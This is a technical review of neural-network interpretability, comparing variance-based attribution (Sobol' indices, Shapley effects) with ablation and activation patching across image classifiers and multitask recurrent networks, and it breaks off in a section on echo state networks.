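# Variance-based attribution and causal ablation of network units under several input factors

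## What variance shares, Shapley credits and ablation each measure

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives, adds a constant and applies a simple nonlinear function. The result is the unit's activation. Units between the input and the output are called hidden units. A large network has hundreds of thousands of them or more, and people who study trained networks usually want to know which ones matter for some behaviour.

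A network unit can matter in two senses. Its activation may respond to a property of the input, such as how blurred a photograph is. Sensitivity analysis, a branch of applied statistics, measures such responses by dividing the variance of a quantity among the inputs that contribute to it. A unit may also matter because the output would change without it. Researchers test for this by ablation, in which they overwrite the unit's activation and record what the network then does. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) makes the same distinction within mechanistic interpretability, the study of networks' inner computations, by separating observation-based methods, which leave the network unchanged, from intervention-based methods, which alter it.

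Variance-based attribution and causal ablation may identify different units, and no published study appears to fully compare them unit by unit for a network whose inputs vary in several ways at once. Any such comparison depends on exact definitions, because "sensitivity", "Shapley value" and "ablation" can each refer to several quantities.

### Units and input factors

In the simplest kind of layer, a unit is a single neuron. *Exploring specialization and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks* (Kharyuk, Matveev and Oseledets, 2025) identifies it with one row of the layer's weight matrix and the matching constant. Networks for images mostly use convolutional layers, which slide small sets of weights across the picture. A unit is then a channel, the map of activations that one set produces. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also contain neurons, but many studies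 of them work with larger parts: attention heads, which carry information between positions in a text, and MLP blocks, which process each position separately and contain most of the neurons.

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) examined transformers with 234 to 1,188 heads and blocks and 229,376 to 350,208 neurons. A result about a block is therefore weak evidence about any one neuron inside it. Here, "unit" means a single neuron or channel, not a head or block.

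An input factor is a property of the input that an experimenter varies on purpose. Kharyuk and colleagues applied several changes to each photograph they used. One of their two sets of changes consisted of brightness, contrast, saturation, hue, a horizontal flip, a rotation and a local blur. They drew the settings at random, treated the class of the pictured object and the order of the changes as further factors, and recorded activations throughout three image classifiers. Text also has input factors. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that the prompt "The Colosseum is in" carries the information that the sentence is in English, that the landmark is the Colosseum, and that the statement concerns a location. An experimenter could vary any of these and hold the rest fixed.

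Varying factors together can reveal effects that varying one factor alone would miss. For example, a unit might track contrast in sharp photographs but stay at zero in blurred ones. Someone who varied contrast using only blurred photographs would conclude that the unit does not respond to contrast. Random combinations of contrast and blur would reveal the dependence, and a variance decomposition quantifies it.

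### Dividing a unit's variance among independent factors

Suppose that the factors determine the input completely, so that a unit's activation h is a function of them. If the experimenter draws the factors at random, h has a variance, Var(h). Suppose also that the factors are independent, meaning that the value of one gives no information about the others. With two factors A and B, the activation then splits into four parts:

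h(A, B) = m + f(A) + g(B) + r(A, B)

Here m is the average activation. The term f(A) is the average activation at a given value of A, minus m, and g(B) is the same thing for B. Whatever remains is r(A, B), the interaction: the part of the response to one factor that depends on the value of the other. Under independence f, g and r are uncorrelated, so their variances add up:

Var(h) = Var(f) + Var(g) + Var(r)

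With more factors there is one term for every subset of them. The mathematician Ilya Sobol' based a family of sensitivity indices on this decomposition in 1993, and two of them matter here. The first-order share of A is the fraction of the unit's variance that A explains alone:

First-order share of A = Var(E[h | A]) / Var(h) = Var(f) / Var(h)

The expression E[h | A] stands for the average of h once A is known. The total share of A adds every interaction in which A takes part. It equals the variance that is left, on average, when all the other factors are fixed:

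Total share of A = E[Var(h | all factors except A)] / Var(h) = (Var(f) + Var(r)) / Var(h)

The last expression holds for two factors. For example, let A be +1 for high contrast and −1 for low, let B be +1 for sharp and −1 for blurred, and let the imagined unit be h = A + AB. Its activation is 2 or −2 in sharp pictures and 0 in blurred ones. The decomposition gives f = A, g = 0 and r = AB. Each non-zero term has variance 1, so Var(h) is 2. Contrast has a first-order share of 0.5 and a total share of 1. Blur has a first-order share of 0, because the mean activation is 0 in both sharp and blurred pictures, and a total share of 0.5.

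The first-order shares in this example add up to 0.5 and the total shares to 1.5. Cho and Joseph (2026) explain in *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* that first-order shares leave out interactions and so sum to at most one, while total shares count each interaction once for every factor in it and so sum to at least one. If a unit has any interactions, neither set of shares divides its variance into parts that add up to the whole.

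The Shapley effect does. It borrows a rule that the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for splitting a team's earnings among its members. Write V(u) for the variance that a set u of factors explains together, V(u) = Var(E[h | factors in u]). Now add the factors one at a time, credit each with the rise in explained variance at the moment it joins, and average that credit over all possible orders. For d factors this gives

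Shapley effect of i = (1 / Var(h)) · Σ [ |u|! (d − |u| − 1)! / d! ] · [ V(u with i) − V(u) ]

where the sum runs over all sets u that do not contain i, and |u| is the number of factors in u. In the contrast unit, contrast adds 1 if it joins first and 2 if it joins after blur. The average is 1.5, and dividing by the variance of 2 gives contrast a Shapley effect of 0.75. Blur gets the remaining 0.25. With independent factors the rule always comes down to splitting each interaction equally among its participants. A factor's Shapley effect then lies between its first-order share and its total share, a result of Art Owen's that Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti (2024), in *The many Shapley values for explainable artificial intelligence*, restate.

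### Dependent factors

Input factors can easily become dependent. Kharyuk and colleagues gave each image change an on/off switch to keep photographs from becoming unrecognisable under too many changes. The strength of a change then depends on its switch, because the strength must be at its neutral value when the switch is off. They computed first-order and total shares in a sampling scheme without switches, and Shapley effects in the scheme with them. Factors in text tend to be dependent because many combinations make no sense. For example, it makes sense to ask which city the Colosseum is in, but hardly which instrument it plays.

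The decomposition fails when the factors are dependent. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, show this with two normally distributed factors of variance 1 and correlation ρ, and a response that is a weighted sum of the two. If both weights are 1 and ρ is 0.5, the recipe above gives f = 1.5A, g = 1.5B and r = −0.5A − 0.5B, so r is not zero even though the response contains no interaction. The mean squares of the three terms add up to 5.25, while the variance of the response is 3. Because the terms are correlated, dividing each mean square by the variance no longer gives shares of the variance.

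Statisticians have proposed other decompositions for dependent factors. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (Iooss and Prieur, 2017) reviews several and finds none as unambiguous as the original. Owen and Prieur raise two objections to the leading candidate. It can give an influential factor negative importance, which ranks that factor below one that has no influence and scores zero. It also fails when some combinations of factor values cannot occur. Their smallest example allows only the pairs (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), so an experimenter cannot vary the second factor while holding the first at 1.

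Shapley effects avoid both problems. They need only the explained variance V(u), which exists for any joint distribution of the factors. Learning one more factor never lowers the explained variance, so no credit is negative, and the credits still sum to one. When the factors are dependent, however, the first-order share is no longer always a lower bound on the Shapley effect, nor the total share an upper bound. Cho and Joseph use the example of a response x1 + x2 whose two factors are perfectly correlated. Either factor alone predicts the response exactly, so both first-order shares are 1. Neither adds anything once the other is known, so both total shares are 0. The Shapley effects are 0.5 each, and of the three measures only they divide the variance between the factors.

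When input factors are dependent, a factor can receive Shapley credit even if the response does not use it. If the response is x1, and x2 has correlation ρ with x1, then x2 receives a Shapley effect of ρ²/2. Cho and Joseph also consider x1 + x2 + 0.001·x3, with a correlation of 0.9 between x1 and x3. The third factor has almost no influence on the response but is assigned 20% of the variance. They favour a different allocation rule that gives it about one part in two million. A large Shapley effect under dependent factors therefore shows that a factor helps to predict a hidden unit's activation, but not that the unit computes anything from that factor.

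### A unit's variance and the output's variance

All the quantities so far describe how one unit's variance divides among input factors. The calculation takes the unit's activation as a function of those factors, uses the activation's variance as the denominator, and does not involve the network's output.

The same mathematics can also attribute the output's variance to units. Borgonovo and colleagues note that the inputs of a Shapley calculation may be the values of neurons in an earlier layer. The function is then the output (or a later neuron), and the variables are the units. The result is each unit's output share, the fraction of the output's variance that the unit accounts for. The two calculations are easy to confuse because papers use the names "Sobol' index" and "Shapley value" for both. They can give very different results for the same unit. For example, all of a unit's variance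 can come from blur while its output share is zero because nothing downstream uses its value.

Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, estimate a quantity of the output-share type for attention and MLP blocks in language models. They run the network on a prompt and record an output Y, which is the model's preference for the correct answer over a wrong one. Then they replace one block's contribution with its contribution on another prompt, record the new output Y′, and compute

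E[(Y − Y′)²] / (2 · Var(Y))

The 2 is there because the mean squared difference between two independent draws of the same quantity is twice its variance. If the blocks vary independently, the result is a total share with blocks as the variables, and it lies between 0 and 1. Real blocks do not vary independently, because they all respond to the same prompt. Guo and colleagues bound the resulting error by two terms. The first reflects how far the replacement is from an exact fresh draw of the block's activity, and the second reflects how far the blocks' joint behaviour is from independence. Choosing the second prompt carefully reduces only the first term.

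*On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks* (Saha, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) removes the hidden layers from the causal diagram and connects a network's inputs directly to its output. It separates what a variable contributes itself from what it passes on, and compares this to a relay race in which one runner finishes late partly because the previous runner handed over late. If the factors completely determine the input and the network adds no randomness, a hidden unit has no variance of its own and passes on only what it inherited.

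### Ablation and patching

Ablating a unit means running the network on an input x, replacing the unit's activation a with another value ã, and running the later layers with that change. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, write the result as M(x | do(a = ã)), where "do" marks an intervention rather than an observation. What the experiment measures depends on ã.

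Zero ablation sets a unit's activation to zero. It is simple, but Heimersheim and Nanda observe that zero has no special meaning for an activation. If a unit's activation is normally around 5, the later layers have never received a zero from it.

Mean ablation replaces a unit's activation with its average over a set of inputs. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) gives an example from a network that solves number puzzles. Certain neurons appeared to commit the network to a digit in a particular cell when only one digit could go there. The researchers collected 1,000 boards with two such cells and mean-ablated the neurons for the cell that the network was about to fill. The probability of the correct digit fell by 0.59, while the score for the other cell's digit barely changed.

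Resample ablation replaces a unit's value with its value on another, randomly chosen input. Miller and colleagues stress that resample and mean ablation both delete the information that varies across the set of inputs and keep whatever is constant. Zero ablation also removes the constant part.

Researchers also have to choose how to score the damage. Li and Subramani use the drop in accuracy, and Guo and colleagues use the squared change in output. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) uses the average fall in the log-probability of the correct answer when a neuron is set to zero, and compares this with a score that involves no intervention. For the second score, the researchers sort a neuron's activations into eight bins and calculate how much the bin reveals about which of two classes a prompt belongs to. They explain that the two rankings can disagree because this calculation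 doesn't use the model's output probabilities. A variance share has the same limitation, since it is also calculated without those probabilities.

Activation patching is ablation with a deliberately chosen replacement. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the network on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt with one activation overwritten by the saved one. The experimenter measures how far the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, and repeats this for every activation of interest. Experimenters also patch in the other direction, copying activations from an intact run into a run on a corrupted input to see which ones restore the correct answer. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka present this version as the standard workflow. Miller and colleagues use "resample ablation" and "activation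 patching" interchangeably, while *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) calls the same operation on neurons "counterfactual ablation". It helps to keep "resample ablation" for a random second input and "patching" for a chosen one.

The choice of second prompt can isolate a single factor. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence locates where the network handles the prompt's language, and patching from the Louvre sentence locates where it handles the landmark. Guo and colleagues do the same for facts, using second prompts that keep either the subject or the relation of the original but not both. In the strict form, factor-specific patching, the two runs differ in only one input factor. With factors A and B, the experimenter starts from an input (A, B), draws a new value A′, computes the unit's activation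 on (A′, B), and copies it into the run on (A, B). The change in output is the part of A's influence that passes through this unit.

All these procedures alter one unit and leave the others intact. This can mislead, most obviously when another unit carries the same signal and compensates for the missing one. Ablation Shapley credit instead averages a unit's contribution over all orders of restoring the ablated units. It uses the Shapley formula above with units in place of factors, and the value of a set of units is the network's performance when every unit outside the set is ablated. Neuron Shapley uses this type of credit to rank the neurons and filters of a trained network. Shapley effects follow the same averaging rule but divide explained variance, whereas ablation Shapley credits divide the results of interventions.

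### Four units and two factors

The following network is this report's own example, small enough for a reader to check every figure by hand. The factors A and B are independent, and each is +1 or −1 with equal chance. There are four hidden units:

h1 = 3A, h2 = A + B, h3 = AB, h4 = 5 + 0.2A

The output is y = h2 + 2·h3 + h4, which does not include h1. The left half of the table gives the share of each unit's variance attributed to A. The right half gives the mean squared change in the output under three interventions on that unit.

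| Unit | First-order share of A | Total share of A | Shapley effect of A | Zero ablation | Mean ablation | Patching, A redrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 = 3A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| h2 = A + B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| h3 = AB | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| h4 = 5 + 0.2A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 25.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

The shares follow from the definitions. Units h1 and h4 vary only with A. Unit h2 has variance 2, half from each factor, with no interaction. All of h3's variance comes from the interaction between A and B. The average of AB over B is zero for every value of A, so A alone explains none of the variance, and the two factors split the Shapley credit.

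For patching, a freshly drawn A′ equals the old A half the time, which changes nothing, and flips A the other half. A flip changes h2 by 2 and therefore the output by 2, so the squared change is 4, which averages to 2 over all draws. It also moves h3 from 1 to −1 or back. Because h3 has weight 2 in the output, the output changes by 4, and the squared change of 16 averages to 8. The flip changes h4 by only 0.4, for an average squared change of 0.08.

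Ranking the units by their first-order share of A puts h1 and h4 joint first, followed by h2 and then h3. Patching ranks them h3, h2, h4, h1, which is the exact reverse apart from the tie. Total shares only partly correct this, because they raise h3 from 0 to 1 but put it level with h1, which has no effect on the output. A share is a fraction of the unit's own variance, so it doesn't measure how large that variance is or how strongly the output depends on the unit.

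The interventions also rank the units differently, because of h4. Zero ablation puts h4 first by a wide margin, with a score of 25.04, of which 25 comes from removing the constant 5 and 0.04 from removing the variation. Mean ablation leaves the constant in place, and h4 drops to third. In real networks, too, the constant part can account for much of a unit's score. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) splits the attribution of an ablation into a mean-activation term and a covariance term, for features that a separate program extracts from language models' activations. Under zero ablation, the covariance term was larger in 52% of the estimates for GPT-2 and 17% for Llama-3.1-8B, so the mean term was often the larger one.

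For the same network, we can divide the output's variance instead. The output is 5 + 1.2A + B + 2AB, with variance 1.44 + 1 + 4 = 6.44. Its three terms, h2, 2·h3 and h4, have variances 2, 4 and 0.04, which add up to 6.04. The remaining 0.40 comes from the covariance between h2 and h4, which both contain A. Units are dependent on one another even when the input factors are independent, so the simple decomposition fails for them. Guo and colleagues' formula, applied to zero ablation of h4, gives 25.04 / 12.88, or about 1.94. They treat any value above 1 as a warning that the intervention has pushed the network outside its normal range, which is the case here.

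Shapley effects with the units as variables sum to one: 0.09 for h1, 0.47 for h2, 0.35 for h3 and 0.09 for h4. Unit h1 gets 9% of the credit, even though the output is computed without it, because h1 reveals A, and A helps to predict the output. Owen and Prieur prove that two variables have equal Shapley effects when each can be calculated exactly from the other, as is the case for h1 and h4.

The ablation Shapley calculation uses mean ablation and scores performance by the mean squared departure from the intact output. Removing h2 increases this departure by 2 if h4 is still in place and by 2.4 if h4 is already gone, so h2's credit is the average, 2.2. The same reasoning gives h4 a credit of 0.24, while h3 gets 4 in every order and h1 gets 0. The credits add up to 6.44, the whole variance of the output, and the fractions for h1 to h4 are 0, 0.34, 0.62 and 0.04. Here h3 ranks first and h2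 second, the reverse of their order in the other Shapley calculation, and h1 has lost all its credit.

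## The case that variance shares find the causal units

The weights of the four-unit network are hand-picked to make sensitivity and causal effect differ. Training instead adjusts weights to reduce the network's errors, so it is unlikely to produce a unit like h1, which follows a factor closely but feeds into nothing. This leads to the most direct argument that the two methods agree: a unit whose variation follows one factor is specialised for that factor, so disturbing such units should disturb the network's handling of it.

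In any network, a unit whose total share of hue is zero keeps the same activation when hue changes and everything else is fixed. Factor-specific patching for hue then overwrites the unit with the value it already has, so the output cannot change. Any unit through which a network uses hue must therefore have a positive total share of hue. But a unit can have a positive share without the network using it for hue, as h1 does. So defenders of variance shares also need an empirical claim, that in trained networks the units that vary most with a factor are mostly units that later layers use for it.

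If variance shares do find the causal units, they save a lot of computation. Each run of a network gives the activation of every unit, so one set of runs is enough to compute the shares for all of them, whereas ablation needs a new set of runs for each unit.

Kharyuk and colleagues treat the claim most fully for image networks. They define specialisation as sensitivity to a property of the input, measured by how much that property contributes to a unit's total variance, and compare it to that of visual cortex neurons that respond to faces or hands. (Whether selective neurons perform the function their selectivity suggests is disputed, as the next section discusses.) They also damaged their networks in proportion to the sensitivities, to check that these reflected something the networks relied on.

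### Sensitivity in three image classifiers

The three networks were AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18, all convolutional classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. On unaltered validation pictures, their top prediction is correct 56%, 69% and 70% of the time, respectively. Only ResNet18 has skip connections, which add a layer's output to the output of a later layer.

Besides the seven image changes listed earlier, from brightness to local blur, Kharyuk and colleagues used a separate set of five: erasing a rectangle, sharpening by a fixed amount, shifting the pixels ("rolling"), converting to grayscale, and applying Gaussian blur to the whole picture. They call these changes augmentations, after the practice of altering training pictures to get more of them. Some have several settings. For erasing, the researchers merged the position, size and shape into one variable.

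Both sets include class, augmentation order and data partition as variables. The partition is whether the picture came from the training or the validation data, with equal chance. Order matters because rotating a picture and then erasing a rectangle gives a different result from erasing first. With these, the first set has eight variables and the second has ten.

The two sampling schemes also expose the networks to different pictures. Every picture went through all five or all seven augmentations, except in the scheme for computing the Shapley effects, where on/off switches left many pictures closer to ordinary photographs. A difference between a unit's first-order share and its Shapley effect can therefore come from the pictures as well as from the formula.

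Both schemes require many samples. To estimate the Sobol indices, the sampler draws two independent settings of all ten variables, then builds hybrids that take one variable from one setting and the other nine from the other. Pairs of inputs that share only hue help estimate hue's first-order share, and pairs that differ only in hue help estimate its total share. Each round uses 22 pictures, two originals and twenty hybrids. With 131,072 rounds, this comes to 2,883,584 samples per unit for AlexNet and ResNet18, and a quarter as many for VGG11. The Shapley effects for AlexNet took 5,242,880 samples, even though the researchers averaged over 256 random orders of the variables rather than all possible orders.

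These are large numbers, but they do not grow with the number of units. Kharyuk and colleagues recorded 205,672 activations in AlexNet, each of them a fully connected neuron or one position in a channel. Ablating every one of these in turn on just 100 pictures would take about 20 million runs. (Ablating whole channels would take far fewer.)

Largely as one would expect of networks that learn to recognise objects, the first-order share of class rises with depth, while the contribution of the augmentations mostly falls. Some deep units, however, remain strongly sensitive to simple changes, such as a channel in the third stage of ResNet18 that responds to rolling and local blur. Sensitivity sometimes even increases with depth, which surprised the researchers. They take such units as possible evidence of specialised structures.

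It is less clear whether a deep unit's sensitivity arises in the unit itself. Kharyuk and colleagues also isolated segments of AlexNet and ResNet18, fed each segment the hue, saturation or brightness channel of the original pictures, and compared the resulting sensitivity patterns with those of the intact network. An isolated segment's pattern was no closer to that of the same segment in the intact network than to those of other segments. They suggest that relative sensitivity may carry through the whole convolutional part of a network. If so, a unit with a high variance share for hue may be passing on what earlier layers computed. Disturbing that unit could still change the network's output, but many other units would have similar shares.

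### The masking test

For each variable, the analysis gives every recorded activation a sensitivity between 0 and 1, and the resulting grid can be used as a mask. Testing the sensitivities takes four steps.

1. Choose a variable, such as hue, and multiply the activations throughout the convolutional layers by a mask made from its sensitivities. The researchers used the raw values, the inverted values (one minus the sensitivity), and thresholded masks that changed only the most sensitive activations. The thresholded masks multiplied the top 50%, 40%, 30%, 20% or 10% by 0, 0.5 or 1.5. That makes seventeen masks per variable.
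2. Measure the accuracy of the masked network on plain pictures, once for each mask.
3. Measure it again on pictures altered by a single augmentation.
4. Compute the Spearman correlation between the two lists of accuracies. This compares only their rank order, and it equals 1 if the masks rank from least to most harmful in the same order on both kinds of picture.

If the sensitivities are right, the correlation should be lowest when the mask and the augmentation concern the same factor, because the mask then damages the activations that the altered pictures disturb most. Most of the published correlations are close to 1. With seventeen values, swapping two neighbours in the ranking gives a correlation of 0.998, so a value such as 0.99 reflects only a few small changes in order.

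The table lists the correlations for matching masks and augmentations in the two networks where the effect is clearest.

| Mask and augmentation | AlexNet, first-order | AlexNet, Shapley | AlexNet, total | VGG11, first-order | VGG11, Shapley | VGG11, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue | 0.716 | 0.730 | 0.998 | 0.576 | 0.650 | 0.998 |
| Erasing | 0.819 | 0.821 | 0.985 | 0.880 | 0.858 | 0.983 |
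| Grayscale | 0.949 | 0.919 | 0.966 | 0.843 | 0.875 | 0.983 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.919 | 0.917 | 0.995 | 0.880 | 0.968 | 0.995 |
| Horizontal flip | 0.998 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Kharyuk and colleagues report that matching worked best for Gaussian blur, grayscale, erasing and hue, and they conclude that the sensitivities correspond to real sensitivity of the network. Total shares do not fit the pattern in most cases, presumably because they include interactions with the other variables. ResNet18 shows much weaker effects than the other two networks. For hue, ResNet18's correlation is about 0.97 with both first-order shares and Shapley effects.

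These four augmentations also lower the accuracy of an undamaged AlexNet the most, by 22 percentage points for hue changes, 22 for grayscale, 17 for erasing and 11 for Gaussian blur. An augmentation that lowers accuracy this much could reorder the accuracies whatever the mask, so low correlations alone would prove little. A fair test compares different masks on the same augmented pictures. For AlexNet with hue-shifted pictures and first-order shares, the correlation is 0.716 with the hue mask, 0.846 with the saturation mask, 0.882 with the local-blur mask and at least 0.98 with every other mask. This is good evidence that the hue mask carries information about colour.

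The evidence about hue in particular is weaker. On pictures with altered saturation, the hue mask lowers AlexNet's correlation to 0.770, while the saturation mask lowers it only to 0.907. With Shapley effects, the mask for Gaussian blur lowers the correlation on sharpened pictures more (to 0.924) than the mask for sharpness does (to 0.988). Blurring and sharpening act on the same visual property, as the researchers point out, and changes of hue and saturation both alter colour. The sensitivities seem to find activations that deal with a family of related changes, which supports a looser claim than that a unit is specific to hue.

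The test had little chance of succeeding for the horizontal flip, where it appears to fail, because flipping lowers AlexNet's accuracy only from 56.3% to 56.2%. Under any mask, accuracy on flipped pictures will therefore be nearly the same as on plain pictures, and the correlation will be close to 1 whether or not the sensitivities are right. Activations do respond to flips, in structured patterns that the Shapley effects pick up, so a factor can evidently cause plenty of variation inside a network while barely affecting its accuracy.

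### What the masks leave open

A low correlation means that the order of the seventeen masks has changed, but it does not show which masks became more harmful. Some masks delete the most sensitive activations, others amplify them, and the inverted mask mainly preserves the insensitive ones. Deleting hue-sensitive activations might make AlexNet worse on hue-shifted pictures, as the specialisation view predicts, or better, by removing the activations that the shift distorts most. Either effect could lower the correlation between the two lists, so telling them apart would require the accuracies for each mask.

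The published procedure also has no random-mask control. Masks for the other variables partly serve as one, since they damage the same layers and the thresholded masks alter the same number of activations. But masks for different variables can differ in the size of their raw values and in whether the most sensitive activations are strong or weak. Shuffling the hue mask's values across activations would show how much of the effect depends on where the sensitive activations are.

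The larger difficulty is that nobody ablated units individually. Each mask acts on the whole convolutional part of the network at once, and because the sensitivities differ by position, it can scale part of a channel and leave the rest unchanged. The result is one accuracy averaged over all classes, which Kharyuk and colleagues call a strong averaging, especially for ResNet18. They recommend finer scores, such as accuracy per class. Their test supports the claim that, across a large population of activations, some of those with high shares of a factor affect how the network handles that factor. It can't show whether the unit with the highest share matters more than the unit in tenth or hundredth place, which an ablation ranking would show.

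### Do the damaged networks favour the sensitive classes?

The same masks also give a more specific prediction. Each unit in a classifier's last layer represents one class, so the units' sensitivities indicate which classes an augmentation affects most. Kharyuk and colleagues identified the five most sensitive classes for each augmentation. They then amplified the most sensitive convolutional activations by a factor of 1.5, ran the network on augmented images, and compared its top five predicted classes with the five most sensitive ones.

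Their score is the Jaccard index, the number of classes in both lists divided by the number in either. Two lists of five classes that share one class score 1/9, or 0.11. Two random lists of five from 1,000 classes would score about 0.003 on average.

Erasing in AlexNet is the strongest example. By first-order share, the five most sensitive classes are screen, television, monitor, lighter and pedestal, most of which show filled rectangles much like those erasing creates. The score rises steadily from 0.067 when the mask amplifies the top half of the activations to 0.137 when it amplifies only the top tenth. That is roughly one shared class per picture, and the rise suggests that the most sensitive activations push hardest towards these classes.

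In VGG11, by contrast, the score for erasing goes from 0.0018 to 0.0009, which is below the random baseline. The three networks and twelve augmentations give 36 combinations, and only six score above 0.01 at any threshold. Apart from erasing in AlexNet, the highest scores are 0.089 for contrast and 0.047 for hue, both in ResNet18. Most of the rest are close to what random lists would give.

Even the AlexNet result has a simpler possible explanation. A blank rectangle makes a picture look a little more like a screen, so the predictions might drift somewhat towards screens even in an unmasked network. The scores at different thresholds all come from masked networks, and without an unmasked score for comparison it is hard to tell how much the mask contributes. The researchers also say that the sensitive classes seem correct even where the predictions do not support them. They attribute the gap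 to their method, which detects the classes a damaged network favours but not the ones it suppresses. That may be so, but if a mismatch with the predictions does not count against the sensitivities, a match can add only limited support.

### Sensitive units and units that vary a lot

Before looking at shares, Kharyuk and colleagues measured each unit's overall variation using the variance and the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the size of the mean. Neither measure was connected with sensitivity to a single augmentation. For instance, one channel of VGG11 was markedly sensitive to erasing but showed no increase in its coefficient of variation.

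The most sensitive units in trained classifiers seem able to resemble the toy unit h4. Its activation follows its factor exactly but varies so little that mean ablation barely affects the output. If so, ranking units by variance share would put many units whose activations vary little near the top.

Kharyuk and colleagues mention that some units with a low coefficient of variation may be impossible to replace by their means, because the network reacts strongly to small disturbances of them. They suggest this as a potential source of instability but do not test it. If such units are common, the size of a unit's variation is also a poor guide to its importance, and researchers would have to measure how strongly the later layers respond.

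### Lesions in networks trained on many tasks

Small recurrent networks provide more direct support. In a recurrent network, each unit receives the other units' activations from the previous time step. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, trained such networks on 15 tasks like those neuroscientists give to animals. In one task, the network receives a direction on a circle, stores it through a delay and then must output it. In the "anti" version, it must output the opposite direction. A separate input indicates the current task.

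They divided every task into periods, such as stimulus, memory and response. For each unit and period, they calculated the variance of the activation across stimuli, with the internal noise switched off, and then divided each unit's values by its largest one. This gives a profile of when the unit responds to the stimulus. The profile rests on the same idea as a Sobol index, that a unit's function can be inferred from how its activation varies under controlled changes of input, but it does not divide the unit's variance among input factors.

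Driscoll and colleagues then grouped units with similar profiles using standard hierarchical clustering, choosing the number of clusters that gave the best separation. In the network they lesioned, 128 units fell into 26 clusters of about five units each. Some clusters varied mainly during the response periods of delayed tasks, others when the stimulus called for an "anti" response, and others while the network had to remember a category.

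A lesion set the output of every unit in a cluster to zero for the whole trial. The researchers present six examples, and in each the damage followed the variance profile:

- Removing the cluster for delayed responses impaired only tasks with a delayed response.
- Removing the cluster for "anti" stimuli disrupted the "anti" memory task and left the network's states in the ordinary memory task almost unchanged.
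- The remaining four lesions concerned the two channels through which stimuli arrive, memory for categories, and memory for directions. They gave the same kind of selective result.

The paper plots the fractional change in performance, with one point for each task, but states no percentages in the text.

These results are persuasive because the researchers also traced how the lesion causes the damage. During a delay, the intact network stores the direction as a position on a ring of stable states. The output weights do not read this ring until it rotates at the time of the response. After the lesion to the delayed-response cluster, the ring barely rotates, so the stored direction never reaches the output, while the earlier stimulus period looks nearly normal. Here the variance profile correctly predicted both which tasks would suffer and at what stage they would fail.

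The evidence still concerns clusters, and it doesn't show whether the unit with the highest variance in a cluster contributes the most. The six lesions cover eight of the 26 clusters, because two lesions each combined two neighbouring clusters. The researchers present the lesions as examples of what some clusters do, and they say that the cut-off between clusters is arbitrary.

Other multitask networks give similar but less clear results. *Multitask computation through dynamics in recurrent spiking neural networks* describes experiments on a network of 256 units that communicate by brief pulses, in which clusters were either lesioned or left as the only active cluster. A cluster's importance for a task could depend considerably on which input channel delivered the stimulus. Battista, Padoa-Schioppa and Wang (2026), in *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*, trained 20 networks on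 five tasks that involve choosing between goods, and found specialised groups of units alongside a shared core. When they removed all recurrent connections, the networks kept information about the offers' values but could no longer choose. Activity that tracked value was therefore not enough for a choice without the connections that compare values.

Driscoll and colleagues also give a reason why variance should indicate use in their networks. Training included a penalty on activity, so any departure from zero increased the loss, and a unit that varied during some period was probably improving performance enough to offset the penalty. The general argument needs this step to explain why units like h1 should be rare. However, the step depends on the penalty, because without one, variation that later layers don't use does not directly increase the loss.

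Driscoll and colleagues' comparison of different networks suggests that the method also requires groups of related computations to line up with individual units. The clusters appeared in networks whose units could only take positive values. Networks with the tanh function, which allows values between −1 and 1, also learned groups of related computations, but each group was spread over combinations of units. Driscoll and colleagues explain that positive values together with the activity penalty push potentially conflicting computations onto separate units. In the tanh networks, computing the variance of one unit at a time does not reveal the groups, so it cannot identify which units to lesion.

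## The case that activity does not show causal contribution

A unit's variance shares depend only on the input factors and the layers that lead up to the unit, but the effect of ablating it also depends on every later layer. In the four-unit network, changing the weight on h3 from 2 to 0 lowers h3's mean-ablation score from 4 to 0, while its total share of A stays at 1. The same is possible in any network, because the layers after a unit can be changed while the layers up to it stay the same. Variance shares alone therefore cannot determine ablation effects.

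Even when a unit has no total share of a factor, and so has no effect under factor-specific patching, ablating it can still remove information about that factor. Suppose one unit has the activation B, another has AB, and the later layers multiply the two. Since B is either +1 or −1, the product is always A. The unit with activation B does not respond to A, but mean-ablating it fixes the output at 0, which removes all information about A. *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory* (Amjad, Liu and Geiger, 2018) gives a similar example, in which two neurons each carry no information about a picture's class but together determine it.

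Defenders of variance shares can accept all this and still hold that training rarely produces such arrangements, so the dispute turns on experiments.

### Activity and contribution in an echo state network

Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024), in *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, tested how well a node's activity indicates its contribution to the output. They estimated a form of ablation Shapley credit from a random sample of node orderings, dividing up the output signal rather than a performance score. Each node therefore gets a credit at every time step, and the credits at each step add up to the output at that step.

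The first tests were three toy cases, each with a single imagined neuron. Its inputs were thirty sine waves, one for each combination of five amplitudes and six frequencies. When the neuron added the waves, each wave's credit was the wave itself. When it doubled the sum, each credit was twice the wave, so the two differed in size but were still perfectly correlated. When it passed the sum through the tanh function, the credits no longer followed the waves in any simple way.

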